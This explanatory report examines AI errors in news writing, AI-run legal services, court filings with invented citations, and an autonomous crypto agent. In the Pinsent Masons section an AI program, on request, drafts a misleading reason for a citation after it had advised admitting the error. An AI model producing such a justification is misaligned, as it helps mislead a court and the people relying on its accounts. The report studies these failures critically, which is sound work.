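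Justin Brown of Brown Brothers Media admitted that bylines before May 2026 "did not identify real people", and the company now says that human editors review and approve articles. But Futurism reports that the sites still seem to publish fully AI-generated articles, including personal essays credited to an "editorial team", and that some bylines that may belong to real people appear on an implausible number of stories each week.

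Some entries on the list involve no known factual error. The Financial Times added a disclaimer to an opinion article because its author, a Harvard professor, had used AI to shorten his draft, which the paper forbids. Less than two weeks later, The Wall Street Journal defended an investor who had used AI to write his column, on the grounds that the opinion was his own. The number of entries therefore depends partly on each newspaper's rules. The list also doesn't include the total number of articles published, so it cannot show whether the rate of AI-related errors per article is rising.

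### Assistants answering the public

The most widely quoted error rate for AI and news comes from a study of consumer chatbots. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran the study with the BBC and describes the method in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 common questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages. The questions included "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", and each came with a request to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible.

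Journalists from the broadcasters then rated 2,709 answers on accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and editorialising (adding a slant that the cited source did not have). They found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers and some problem, minor or significant, in 81%.

Sourcing problems were the most common, with significant ones in 31% of answers, often because the cited page did not support the claim. Significant accuracy problems, which are closer to what most people mean by errors, appeared in 20%. Gemini had significant problems of some kind in 76% of its answers, and without it the overall share of answers with a significant problem would have been about 34%. Of the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quotation, 12% had a significant problem with the quotation's accuracy, which fits Atassi's experience in Cleveland.

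The broadcasters had an interest in the result, because they use it to argue for stronger obligations on AI companies, and a rating of "significant" leaves room for judgement. But many errors were clear. For example, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as the current pope after his death, and Copilot's answer also gave the date he died.

The study also found signs of improvement. Of the answers the BBC received, 51% of 362 had significant problems in the first round, in December 2024, compared with 37% of 237 in the second. The BBC tested mostly paid versions in the first round and free ones in the second, so the comparison may understate the progress.

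The EBU does not seem to have repeated the study in 2026. In July it was still citing the 2025 figures at a United Nations event, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). Polskie Badania Czytelnictwa, a Polish readership research organisation, presented its own replication in January. *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* (Markowska, 2026) describes the results as similar.

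Chatbots scored much better on a newer test with an easier task. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots on 2,100 multiple-choice questions based on BBC News articles, usually within a day of publication, over two weeks in February 2026. Four of the six answered more than 90% correctly, and the best reached 95.6%. In a separate one-day test without answer options, accuracy was 16–17% lower on average. When questions contained a subtle falsehood, accuracy fell to between 19% and 70%, depending on the model. A chatbot that picks the right option may also cite the wrong page or leave out essential context, which the EBU's journalists would have marked down. Comparing the two studies therefore can't show how much the error rate fell between 2025 and 2026.

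Neither study tested a newsroom system. A chatbot answering a question from the public has to find the answer on the web, whereas the Plain Dealer's system receives a reporter's notes. The difference probably matters a good deal, because Suzgun and colleagues traced over 70% of the errors to finding the wrong source or missing the relevant material. When a chatbot found the right source, it almost always extracted the right answer.

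The Post's podcast system started with the right articles, yet most of its scripts still failed. Retelling a whole article as a conversation leaves far more room for error than extracting one fact. The Post also graded more strictly, with testers failing a script when in doubt. In *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI answers about political news, raters called a claim false only if the evidence clearly contradicted it. A doubtful sentence could therefore count as an error at the Post but as accurate in NewsBench.

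### How often human reporters are wrong

Human journalists also make many errors. The best-known American figure comes from a survey that Scott Maier, a journalism researcher, published in 2005. He asked people who had been sources for local stories in 14 newspapers to check those stories, and they reported at least one error in 61% of the stories. Some errors were wrong names or figures, while others were matters of judgement, such as misleading emphasis.

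This 61% and the EBU's 45% are not directly comparable, so they do not show that chatbots are more accurate than reporters. Maier counted any error that a source perceived, however small, while the 45% covers only problems that journalists rated significant. People who appear in a story know details that no outside assessor could check, but they may also call an unflattering sentence inaccurate. Maier also looked at finished local articles, whereas the EBU looked at short answers to questions about mostly national and international news.

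The Plain Dealer could make a fairer comparison at little cost by sending Maier's questions to people named in its AI-drafted stories and in stories its reporters wrote themselves about the same counties, without telling them which kind of story they were in. Any difference in their answers would still partly reflect which stories the paper chose to give the AI, unless it assigned them at random.

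Until someone does this, corrections are as poor a guide here as at Redazione Zero. In a later study, Maier found that newspapers corrected fewer than 2% of the articles in which sources had identified a factual error, so Atassi's clean record after six weeks is weak evidence that the rewrite desk makes few errors. Similarly, Business Insider's early correction may mainly show that someone was reading carefully.

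## Garfield AI, a law firm whose casework is done by software

In spring 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, authorised its first AI-based law firm, Garfield AI. The firm helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court, where the procedure is simpler than in other civil cases. Defendants have more reason to look for mistakes in a claim than newspaper readers have to look for them in a story. Philip Young, who had spent his career on large commercial disputes in the City of London, got the idea from helping his brother-in-law, a plumber, chase unpaid bills. He built the system with Daniel Long, a quantum physicist.

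Garfield's software reads documents, looks up companies, drafts letters and files papers with the court, so it is an AI agent in most respects. It works at any hour, but the client must approve each step before it takes effect, which makes it much less autonomous than a news site that publishes overnight.

### From invoice to trial bundle

The table follows a claim up to trial. It draws on Young's accounts in Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm* and in *Introducing Garfield AI*, an episode of his podcast, Litigating AI, and on reports of the firm's first trial.

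| Stage | What the software does | What the client does |
|---|---|---|
| First check | Reads the invoice and any contract, checks that the claim is small enough and in time, and looks up whether a debtor company is solvent | Uploads the documents and corrects anything the software has misread |
| Letter before action (a formal demand that threatens court proceedings) | Drafts and sends the letter, then drafts an answer to any reply | Checks the facts, approves the letter and pays £7.50 plus VAT |
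| Claim form and particulars (the sum owed and the facts behind it) | Drafts them and files them electronically | Approves and pays |
| Debtor's response | Applies for judgment if the debtor is silent, or helps answer an admission, defence or counterclaim | Supplies the missing facts and approves the answer |
| Directions questionnaire (a form about how the court should run the case) and disclosure | Drafts the form and helps to produce documents | Supplies the documents and approves the form |
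| Witness statements | Drafts them | Approves them, though only each witness knows if their own is true |
| Trial bundle (the file of papers for the hearing) | Assembles it and can draft a written argument | Approves it |

Young said in Legal Futures' *Pioneering AI law firm untroubled by impact of Mazur* that a qualified solicitor oversees every case and "checks each document before it is sent".

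The client and the solicitor are likely to catch different errors. A plumber knows whether the bill was for £1,200 or £2,100, but probably not whether the claim uses the right interest rate. The solicitor knows the rate, but cannot tell from the papers that the plumber promised a discount over the phone. An invented detail could get past both if the client approves a draft because a law firm produced it and the solicitor assumes that the client has checked the facts.

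The debtor may catch an error in the claim, but only by responding. If the debtor doesn't respond, the court can enter judgment without a hearing, so nobody tests the facts. If the invoice had an old address, the debtor may not hear of the case until after judgment and would then have to ask the court to set the judgment aside.

### Why small debts suit software

Long describes a small debt claim as a series of "closed problem spaces". The court's rules fix the order of the steps, and a debtor who receives a claim form can only pay, admit the debt, defend the claim or ignore it. Most disputes are about facts, so the software has to do little legal research.

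The founders explain in the American Arbitration Association's *Garfield Law* that conventional code containing Young's rules controls which steps are available, and language models read documents and draft text within those limits. For example, a creditor usually has six years to sue on an ordinary contract, or twelve if the contract is a deed. A language model might get this deadline wrong in a convincing paragraph, but code that compares two dates will get it right every time, provided the model has copied the correct date from the invoice.

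Much of the remaining risk is therefore in reading the documents. In Long's example, the software has to assign a company number on an invoice to either the client or the debtor. It shows the client its choice and prompts them for corrections. This task is easier than most of those the EBU gave to chatbots, because the client has already supplied the right document.

Long says the team spent more time testing the product than building it. In some tests, a language model played a user with a small debt, or with no valid claim, to see whether Garfield classified the case correctly. This makes it easy to test many routes through the procedure, but simulated clients are probably more orderly than real ones, who may upload the wrong contract, for example. The founders have not published the results.

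Young said on his podcast that language models could not yet handle claims for hundreds of thousands of pounds, though he thought that might change within a couple of years.

### The SRA's conditions

The SRA described the safeguards in its 2025 announcement, *SRA approves first AI-driven law firm*. Garfield takes a step only with the client's approval. Named solicitors are responsible for all of the system's outputs and for anything that goes wrong. The firm must carry the minimum insurance that every regulated firm needs. The SRA also sought assurances about quality checks, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, and announced closer oversight of claims during the launch phase.

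The system is not allowed to propose case law. This removes the best-known risk of AI in court papers, invented citations, but a model could still invent a delivery date or a contract term. The SRA describes the insurance as protection for clients, a group that does not include debtors who receive mistaken demands.

Approval took eight months, and in August 2025 Young said he was meeting the regulator every quarter. Yet the firm's entry in the SRA's *Register of licensed bodies (ABS)* contains only general licence terms, none specific to AI. It lists Young as head of legal practice and head of finance and administration. He is also chief executive and wrote some of the early code, so the person who is accountable for the checks has a strong interest in the product's success.

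### Every document or a sample

In May 2025 Young told the Law Gazette, a magazine for solicitors, that he was personally checking every output. He told Legal Futures that he planned to move to "risk-based sampling" once he was confident in the results. The SRA's announcement contains nothing about sampling.

There is no public sign that the firm has moved to sampling. Young was still reviewing everything in August 2025. Commenting later on the Mazur ruling, he said he would recruit more solicitors if there were too many documents for him to handle, which suggests that he had postponed or dropped sampling. The UK government's *AI growth lab case studies* (2026) describes the service as operating "under the supervision of a regulated solicitor", but that could also be true if the solicitor read only one letter in ten. The published licence has no term about sampling, so the firm could probably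 make the change without outsiders noticing.

One person could still read every document at the volumes the firm has reported. If each of its roughly 600 claims has produced five documents, that makes 3,000 in a little over a year, or about 12 per working day. At ten minutes each, reading them would take two hours a day.

Bulk claims would strain this arrangement. Garfield advertises a connection to the accounting software Xero that lets a business select many overdue invoices at once. If a company selected 200, Young would need over 33 hours to read the letters at the same pace. A misread column in the client's accounts could also put the same error in all 200 letters.

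### The trial at Wandsworth

Garfield's first trial took place on 14 May 2026 at Wandsworth County Court in London. Tamires Camal Taquidir, a freelance human resources consultant, claimed £7,000 in unpaid fees from a hospitality business, which hired solicitors and counterclaimed. After a three-hour hearing with barristers on both sides, the judge awarded her the full amount and dismissed the counterclaim. Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence-based law firm wins in court* puts her Garfield fees at about £400. That figure may not include her barrister's fee, and the court charges its own fees.

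She had used the software for everything from the letter before action to the trial bundle, including four witness statements, according to Legal Futures' *First court case win for AI-powered law firm*. She decided not to represent herself at the hearing, so Young asked the clerks at a barristers' chambers for names. She chose Dominic Li, and Garfield instructed him. Li later called the AI-drafted documents "more than sufficient for the purposes of this trial".

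Young takes it as a compliment that the judge did not comment on the papers, although Garfield's name appeared throughout them. The judge's silence is weak evidence of quality, since judges in small claims see many badly prepared cases and have little reason to review the drafting. It is probably stronger evidence that the defendant's solicitors exposed no serious mistake in the documents, since they would have gained from doing so.

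The case depended on whether the parties had made an oral agreement and on what terms. Li presented that dispute in court, and the judge decided whom to believe. Clear statements may have helped, but a claimant with a sound case can win with mediocre documents. The judgment is unreported (Slaughter and May, *First court case win for AI powered law firm*), so outsiders can't see how much the documents contributed.

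### Whether a lawyer was involved before trial

Legal Cheek's *Robot triumphs at Wandsworth CC* reported that Garfield won "without a single lawyer handling the pre-trial work". *AI law firm wins court case in legal profession first* (Robbie, 2026) went further, saying that no lawyer was "overseeing" it.

Legal Cheek's version could be true if "handling" means drafting. Robbie's version contradicts Young's assurance that a solicitor checks each document. If nobody oversaw these papers, the firm either broke that promise or had quietly changed its practice, and its conduct would be hard to reconcile with the supervision the SRA described. More likely, Young read them and the headlines didn't mention him. He also found the barrister, which is pre-trial work by a lawyer. Foot Anstey's *Garfield AI's first court victory*, an analysis by another law firm, concludes that "this was not autonomous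 litigation".

Young's own legal argument also suggests that he is responsible for the casework. In *Mazur v Charles Russell Speechlys*, the High Court had held that an unqualified employee could not conduct litigation even under a solicitor's supervision, as Legal IT Insider's *Garfield Law shares "£7k in 5 minutes" debt recovery* reported. Young replied that the ruling did not affect Garfield because software is not a person and therefore cannot "conduct litigation" in the statutory sense. If the software did not conduct Camal Taquidir's case, somebody else must have. She could have conducted it herself, with the software as an aid, but Garfield presents itself as her law firm, so the responsibility more naturally falls on Young.

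The firm has added to the confusion. It advertises "No solicitor needed" in its Xero listing, and Young called the win the first by "an AI lawyer against human opposition". But when the Law Gazette tried to interview Garfield's chatbot, the chatbot replied that it was not a lawyer and that anyone wanting legal advice should instruct a solicitor.

No published account gives the number of corrections Young made to the drafts. The software did impressive work if he approved all four witness statements unchanged, but the win would owe more to his experience as a litigator if he rewrote them.

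### More than 600 claims

Garfield reports that by June 2026 clients had started over 600 claims on its platform, and that it had recovered or resolved more than £500,000 for them. "Resolved" may include claims that settled for less than the full debt, but the Law Gazette describes the whole £500,000 as "recovered". The total averages roughly £830 per claim started, though individual claims ranged from about £30 to £10,000.

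Garfield has not published an error rate, the number of claims its clients lost or withdrew, or the number of complaints. The totals don't separate debts paid after a letter from those that needed a judgment. They can also include money that wasn't owed. If Garfield demands £300 from someone who has already paid, and that person pays again to avoid court, the total rises by £300.

The firm probably has the data to answer most of these questions. Long says the system records each user's route through a claim, and Young has said the firm can track the quality of its results mathematically. The most useful figures would be the share of drafts that a solicitor had to correct and the share of default judgments that courts later set aside. User reviews can't replace these figures, as Garfield's Xero listing had only three in July 2026, all with five stars, and one was under the name Philip Young.

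### Who benefits from cheaper claims

The argument for accepting some errors is that many creditors would otherwise get no legal help. In the small claims court, the winner generally cannot recover a lawyer's full fees from the loser, so hiring a lawyer to pursue a £2,000 debt can cost more than the creditor recovers. According to Young, Camal Taquidir could not afford lawyers, and there would have been no case without Garfield. Other creditors might turn to a general chatbot, which no regulator supervises and which may invent the law. Young says the SRA told him Garfield would be good enough if it performed like a reasonably competent human.

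This argument is strong for the freelancer and the plumber, but they are not the only users. In the months after the launch, law firms made up about two-fifths of Garfield's users, and 60% of those firms were chasing money owed to them, according to Legal Futures' *Lawyers using AI law firm to recover their debts*. By those figures, roughly a quarter of all users were law firms collecting for themselves. Garfield may have saved these firms time, but they already had access to lawyers.

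Cheap claims can also shift costs to the people who receive them. The Wandsworth defendant paid for a solicitor and a barrister to fight a claim that cost the claimant about £400 in Garfield fees, and a defendant who wins generally can't recover such costs either. Some will pay a doubtful claim because defending it would cost more. Foot Anstey expects more claims and more pressure on debtors, and leaves open whether access to justice will improve or the courts will just get busier. Young replies that defendants benefit from receiving a properly prepared claim, which seems right when the debt is real.

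### Kyra Law

Kyra Law, which took its first clients in April 2026, uses AI for start-ups' commercial work, such as the contracts for a funding round. These matters vary more than small debts, and the firm relies more openly on its lawyers. It employs three full-time solicitors and one part-time. Rose (2026) reports in *AI-native startup looking to "redesign how a law firm works"* that everything the firm sends out goes through a qualified solicitor. Co-founder Joey Irwin says the AI's accuracy "varies a lot by the type of work" and improves over time, but he gives no error rate.

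The SRA does not currently regulate Kyra as a firm, so its insurance rules for firms do not apply, though Kyra may have bought cover voluntarily. Garfield had to be regulated, and therefore insured, because it needed a licence to conduct litigation.

Kyra's AI has the most freedom in the firm's administration. Irwin says it handles this work largely autonomously, including invoices and identity checks on new clients. An identity check that wrongly clears a client could therefore pass without any lawyer seeing it, whereas a solicitor may catch a faulty clause in an investment agreement.

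## Court filings with invented cases that lawyers did not check

Most lawyers whom courts have punished for citing invented cases had used a chatbot or a drafting tool that responded to their requests. No unattended agent seems to have filed anything in the cases below. In each, a qualified lawyer was responsible for the text and read it, or could have read it, before it reached the court. If lawyers can miss invented cases under these conditions, requiring human approval will not by itself make a more autonomous system safe.

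The error is also unusually easy to catch. A citation in an American brief normally gives the volume and page where the decision was printed, so anyone with a legal database can look it up in a minute or two. Garfield avoids the problem because its software isn't allowed to propose case law, but most litigators can't work without case law.

### Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue

The toy company Flycatcher sued a group of sellers for trademark infringement in federal court in the Southern District of New York. In June 2025 Steven Feldman, the lawyer for one of the sellers, Affable Avenue, filed a brief asking the court to dismiss the claim. Of the 60 cases he cited, 14 (23%) did not exist. Others were real but did not contain the words he quoted.

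Joel MacMull, who represented another defendant, noticed the errors within two days. He sent Feldman a list of them and asked him to withdraw the brief. Feldman asked MacMull to check a new draft and falsely claimed to have already notified the court. MacMull then notified the court himself.

In *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, Judge Katherine Polk Failla describes how Feldman said he prepared the brief. He said he had no time to visit the bar association's library, which had the main commercial databases, so he found cases through Google. He then used AI to review the brief three times, first with the research tool vLex, then with a citation checker called Paxton AI, and finally with "AI to check again". He admitted that he had not fully checked the citations himself. He suggested that the AI reviews had introduced the errors and that he had mistaken them for corrections.

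Failla did not believe that explanation. She concluded that Feldman had used AI to generate the false citations and never properly verified them. The case is weak evidence about how well the three tools work as verifiers, because nobody established what they were given or what they returned. It is better evidence about the human reviewer, since Failla held that Feldman would have broken the rules even if his whole account were true, because he had cited cases without reading them.

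The errors continued after the court ordered Feldman to explain himself. His response attributed words from a law firm's article to the real decision that the article discussed. In August, while waiting for his sanctions hearing, he filed another brief that cited a non-existent case, *Himmelstein v. Comcast*. The volume and page he gave fall in the middle of a criminal appeal. He had cited the real *Himmelstein* case correctly in an earlier letter. He knew by August that the judge was examining his citations, so ignorance of the risk cannot explain the error.

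On 5 February 2026, Failla entered default judgment against Affable, so the company lost without a ruling on its defence. A client is generally bound by what its lawyer does in court. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026) suggests that Affable's remedy is now presumably to sue Feldman for malpractice.

### Rule 11 and bad faith

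Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who presents a paper to a federal court certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. In *Park v. Kim* (2024), the federal appeals court that covers New York held that this inquiry requires at least reading the cases cited, and so confirming that they exist. The duty is the same whether a trainee, a chatbot or the lawyer wrote the first draft.

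When an opponent asks for sanctions under Rule 11, the lawyer normally has 21 days to withdraw the filing first, and carelessness can be enough for a penalty. When a judge starts the process herself, the lawyer gets no such period, and the judge may act as accuser, fact-finder and sentencing judge. New York's federal courts therefore require her to find subjective bad faith, so that lawyers can argue boldly without fearing punishment for an honest mistake. The same standard applies when she uses the court's inherent power to punish abuse.

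Failla could sanction Feldman for conscious avoidance, meaning that he was aware of a high probability that his method would produce false citations and avoided confirming it. She did not have to find that he knew the cases were fake. A lawyer who honestly trusts a tool might therefore escape this kind of sanction the first time, but honest trust is much harder to claim after a warning.

Default judgment is a last resort, even after a court finds bad faith. Failla also considered the harm to others, whether there was a pattern, whether Feldman had corrected his errors and whether he was likely to repeat them. She gave particular weight to the pattern.

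In October 2026 she awarded $38,877.59 in fees and costs for MacMull's work. According to Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026), the request was for $43,086.59 at $575 an hour, and she cut the fees by 10%, mainly because Feldman practises alone and has limited means. Those figures work out to about 73 hours of work, some of it on the fee request itself. Feldman could have looked up all 60 citations in two hours at two minutes each.

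Failla rejected his argument that MacMull's work was unnecessary, reasoning that courts depend on other lawyers to report faulty citations. The law firm Greenberg Traurig thinks the award may give lawyers a financial reason to check their opponents' filings.

### Three other failed checks

After *Jordan v. Chicago Housing Authority* had gone to trial, a partner at an Illinois firm with roughly 440 lawyers used ChatGPT to write part of a filing. According to Mondaq's *AI Court Filing Sanctions*, she knew that other partners would review her work, and several did. But the lead lawyer did not consider checking the cited cases to be part of his final review, and each lawyer could assume that someone else had checked them.

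The lead lawyer argued that only one of 58 cited cases was false. The plaintiffs then found 14 instances where a cited case did not support the firm's point, including invented quotations. In December 2025 the court fined the firm $50,000 and a lawyer $10,000. It treated the firm's later misstatements about the extent of the problem as more serious than the use of AI.

More training would probably not have helped much. The partner who wrote the passage had published on the dangers of unverified AI, and another court had sanctioned her over at least 12 invalid citations. The firm had once required approval from its leadership and IT department before anyone used AI in a brief, but by then it only told users to review the output meticulously.

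In Louisiana, a law clerk found invented quotations in a draft that a lawyer had written with Claude. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). Judge Jerry Edwards Jr found seven quotations that were absent from the original rulings or misrepresented them. He fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course, but granted part of the motion.

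The clerk checked only the first draft. When a language model corrects a passage, it writes new text, which can contain new errors. The same would be true of an agent that revises its work after a verifier agent blocks it, so the verifier has to check the revision as thoroughly as the original.

Sullivan & Cromwell, a prestigious Wall Street law firm, had an AI policy and a second review. In April 2026 it filed an emergency motion in the American insolvency case of Prince Global Holdings. Legal Cheek (2026) reports that the opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, found that the motion misquoted the Bankruptcy Code, misdescribed legal authorities and cited a case that did not exist.

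Sullivan & Cromwell partner Andrew Dietderich told the judge that the firm had not followed its own protocols, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Apologizes to Judge for AI Hallucinations* (2026). The firm's standard review also missed the errors, Bar and Bench's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises to US court for filing errors* reported. Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* (2026) reports that the firm rechecked its other filings in the case and found no more errors that it attributed to AI. The motion asked for relief before the other side had been heard, when a judge most needs to be able to trust the filings.

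### The Pinsent Masons letters

Judge Mullen's (2026) judgment about the law firm Pinsent Masons, *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith*, gives the fullest public record of such a failure, because the firm handed over 59 pages of its associate's conversations with an AI program. The judge goes through them almost minute by minute.

In March 2026 the firm asked the High Court in London to transfer several insolvency cases away from a practitioner who was changing firms. Mullen asked what power allowed the court to release the practitioner from liability as a liquidator. A junior associate, identified in the judgment as Lawyer A, put the question to the program, which the firm was piloting. The program's answer cited rule 12.37(5) of the insolvency rules as an express power, and a later answer gave the rule's purported wording. The real rule 12.37(5) contains no such power and only limits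 who may apply.

The program's answers repeatedly advised checking the text on the government's legislation website, but the associate does not appear to have done so. Partner Steven Cottee called the draft letter "good to go" without looking up the rule. Samantha Poulton, a senior associate, then gave it only a cursory review because Cottee had approved it. She had once looked for such a power and not found one, but assumed that her colleague had found something she had missed.

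After both approvals, the associate asked the program where the quotation came from. The program could not verify the wording and recommended either quoting the official text or presenting the passage as a paraphrase. The associate removed the quotation marks but kept the words "provides as follows" and sent the letter nine minutes after the program's last warning.

Neither supervisor knew that AI had been involved. The associate may have shown automation bias, but the supervisors were trusting a qualified solicitor. A label on the AI-written passage might have prompted them to look up the rule. The program's warnings would have been even more useful, but only the associate saw them.

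Mullen looked up the rule and asked for an explanation. The associate pasted the rule's real text into the program, which now replied that the quoted words were not in it and that the firm should admit this frankly. The associate instead asked for a reply that included a reason for having cited the rule, and the program produced one. Poulton, who thought the invented text summarised genuine research, approved a second letter on that basis. Mullen found both letters misleading.

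The firm had already reported itself to the SRA, and Mullen left further investigation to the regulator. He made no final findings about the lawyers and decided not to pursue contempt proceedings. He wrote that if the firm had given the true reason and apologised at once, he might have required only payment of its clients' extra costs.

No opponent could have caught the error, because applications of this kind are uncontested and judges almost always decide them without a hearing. Mullen found it because he knew that part of the rules and was surprised by a power he had never seen. A judge with less experience of insolvency might have accepted the letter. A law firm would probably give an agent this kind of routine, unopposed paperwork first.

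### Counting cases without counting filings

Lawyers for other parties found the errors in New York, Illinois and the Prince case, while judges found them in Louisiana and London. But opposing lawyers are not a reliable safeguard. The Straits Times reported that a federal judge in Mississippi sanctioned lawyers on both sides of one case for citing non-existent cases. Court decisions can't show how often firms catch such errors before filing, because those errors never reach a judge.

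The standard source on the size of the problem is *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database by Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist. It includes decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on content invented by AI. It leaves out mere allegations, with some exceptions that Charlotin decides case by case. He is also developing a commercial reference checker, so he benefits from attention to the problem, but anyone can look up the decisions he lists.

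eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) recorded two of the earlier totals. Mondaq (2026) gives the figure for August, and Vaquill AI (2026) reports the latest, of which 1,492 cases were American.

| Date | Cases in the database | Average added per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June 2025 | 149 | |
| 16 December 2025 | 690 | 2.8 |
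| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | 5.0 |
| 11 August 2026 | 1,870 | 4.8 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.2 |

Since December 2025, the database has grown at a steady rate of about five cases a day, much faster than before. These rates are based on when Charlotin added cases, so they also depend on how quickly he and his contributors find them.

None of these figures is an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepared with AI. The count is roughly *N × e × d*, where *N* is the number of AI-assisted filings, *e* is the share that contain invented content and *d* is the share of those that someone notices, a court writes about and Charlotin records. If *N* triples, *e* halves and *d* stays the same, the count rises by 50% even though an AI-assisted filing is half as likely to contain invented content.

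eDiscovery Today doubts that better detection explains the growth, since people would then also have found many more cases from 2023 and 2024. This argument is fairly weak. Lawyers check an opponent's brief while the case is under way and have little reason to return to old ones, so closer attention now would mostly uncover recent errors.

Many of these cases also differ from the ones above because they had no professional reviewer. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) cites an analysis by LawDistrict in which people without a lawyer accounted for 60% of the American cases.

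LawDistrict also classified 3,609 individual errors. About 53% were citations of non-existent cases, 26% misrepresented real cases and 20% were false quotations. Software that only checks whether a case exists would miss nearly half of these errors. To find the rest, someone has to open the decision, compare the quotations with the text and understand the ruling well enough to tell whether the filing misrepresents it.

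UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites hallucination rates of 17–33% for legal research tools that retrieve real documents before answering. Those rates are per test question, and a lawyer can still correct an answer before filing. To estimate how often filings contain invented cases, researchers could check every citation in a random sample of filings from courts that require lawyers to disclose AI use. Mondaq lists federal courts in New Jersey, northern Texas and northern Illinois among them. The estimate would still depend on honest disclosure, and lawyers who don't check citations may also be careless about disclosing AI use.

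### The effect of sanctions

Sanctions have not visibly reduced the number of cases. Legal Reader reports 574 American cases in the first half of 2026, compared with 526 in all of 2025. Mondaq reports that seven courts sanctioned lawyers or litigants for AI fabrications in the first six days of August. It also quotes a federal appeals court, which said in June that the problem "shows no sign of abating".

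Some people persist after a penalty or warning. The Illinois partner had already been through one sanctions case, and Feldman ignored repeated warnings. Greenberg Traurig's *Three Strikes And You're Out* (2026) describes a New York plaintiff that kept filing motions with non-existent cases after a judge had penalised it and its lawyer and restricted further filings. The first penalties in that case were mainly for other misconduct, so it better illustrates a litigant's determination than a failure of penalties to deter AI errors.

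These examples can't show that sanctions have no effect. AI use has probably grown quickly, and there might have been even more cases without sanctions. Sanctions could also be deterring lawyers while the number of self-represented litigants keeps rising. Testing that would require comparing the two groups over time and knowing how many people in each use AI.

Fines probably have only a modest deterrent effect. LawDistrict puts the recorded total at just over $1.15 million. That averages about $1,000 for each of the roughly 1,100 American cases from 2025 and the first half of 2026, though a few large awards make up much of the total and many people pay nothing. A lawyer who expects not to be caught may find it cheaper to risk a fine than to spend several hours checking citations. Losing the right to practise would be a much stronger deterrent for lawyers, but it wouldn't affect people who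 aren't lawyers.

Ignorance is also becoming a less convincing explanation. Ott (2026), in *3 Strategies To Reduce AI Sycophancy In Legal Work*, assumes that every lawyer now knows about fake cases and sanctions. Some courts have therefore begun to impose specific requirements. Since June 2026, Florida has required everyone who signs a filing to certify that they have verified any AI-generated content. This removes the excuse, offered in Illinois, that checking was somebody else's job, but a hurried lawyer can still sign the certificate without reading the brief.

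Using more AI tools is a poor substitute for reading the cases. In August a Connecticut court fined a lawyer $3,500 and referred him to the state bar over a filing that contained four false quotations and four misrepresented rulings. He had drafted it with ChatGPT, Claude and a third tool. The case shows that using several tools does not guarantee an independent check. A dedicated verifier might still work, since these tools may have helped to write the filing without being used to check one another's output.

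### Agents at large firms

Large firms are now trying agents that could do more of this work themselves. In late October 2026, The Information's *‘Skeptical’ Lawyers Highlight Growing Pains of AI Agents* described lawyers as sceptical of them. It also reported that many executives expect white-collar workers, especially those who aren't software engineers, will need some time before they can use the latest tools effectively.

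That is useful as a report of opinion but provides little evidence about reliability. No large firm appears to have published an error rate for its agents or the share of their drafts that lawyers had to correct. Clients cannot infer reliability from a firm's reputation either. *Pinsent's AI Slip-Up Prompts Warnings On Lawyer Oversight* (Faulkner, 2026) reports that the Pinsent Masons ruling undermined the profession's "arrogance" in believing that only small firms and inexperienced lawyers had this problem.

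Lawyers have good reason to be sceptical of agents that write to courts. The Pinsent Masons program at least flagged its uncertainty to a person who could have acted on it. An agent working overnight might record the same uncertainty in a log and send the letter anyway. Firms could prevent this with a fixed rule that blocks any letter containing a quotation the agent has not matched to an official source. That rule would have stopped the first Pinsent Masons letter, whatever the associate and the two supervisors believed about it, but not the second, which cited real provisions and gave a misleading account of how the firm had used them.

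## Trading agents that act on their own, and who bears the loss

The lawyers who filed invented cases could have read them first, but a trading agent can spend its owner's money before anyone sees the order, and the owner often can't get it back. Conventional software has traded without human approval for decades, so finance has older rules for automated mistakes than journalism or law. In 2026 several American brokers began letting ordinary customers use AI agents to trade for them, under terms that make the customer bear the losses.

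### Lobstar Wilde's tip

On 20 February 2026 Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, gave an AI agent called Lobstar Wilde a wallet containing $50,000 in the cryptocurrency SOL and told it to turn the money into $1 million. In his announcement on X, quoted by HODL FM, he wrote, "Told him make no mistakes." The agent had its own X account and could send funds without human approval. According to ForkLog, strangers soon created a token named after it, LOBSTAR, and the agent received about 5% of the supply as a gift.

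On 22 February an X user asked the agent for 4 SOL, then worth about $310, to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent meant to send a small tip but sent all 52.4 million of its LOBSTAR tokens. It valued them at about $250,000, according to the comparison website Finder, while SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* gives $441,000. Such figures multiply the number of tokens by the latest price, but a large sale of a thinly traded token lowers that price. The recipient got only about $40,000, according to DEXTools' *AI Agent Lobstar Wilde Accidentally Transfers $250K in Tokens*. Pash's original $50,000 was not part of the transfer.

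Pash blamed a crash that reset the agent's session. DEXTools reports that the agent lost its stored state and then mistook its entire holding for tokens it had just bought. The agent could still have read its correct balance on the public blockchain, but it no longer knew where the tokens had come from.

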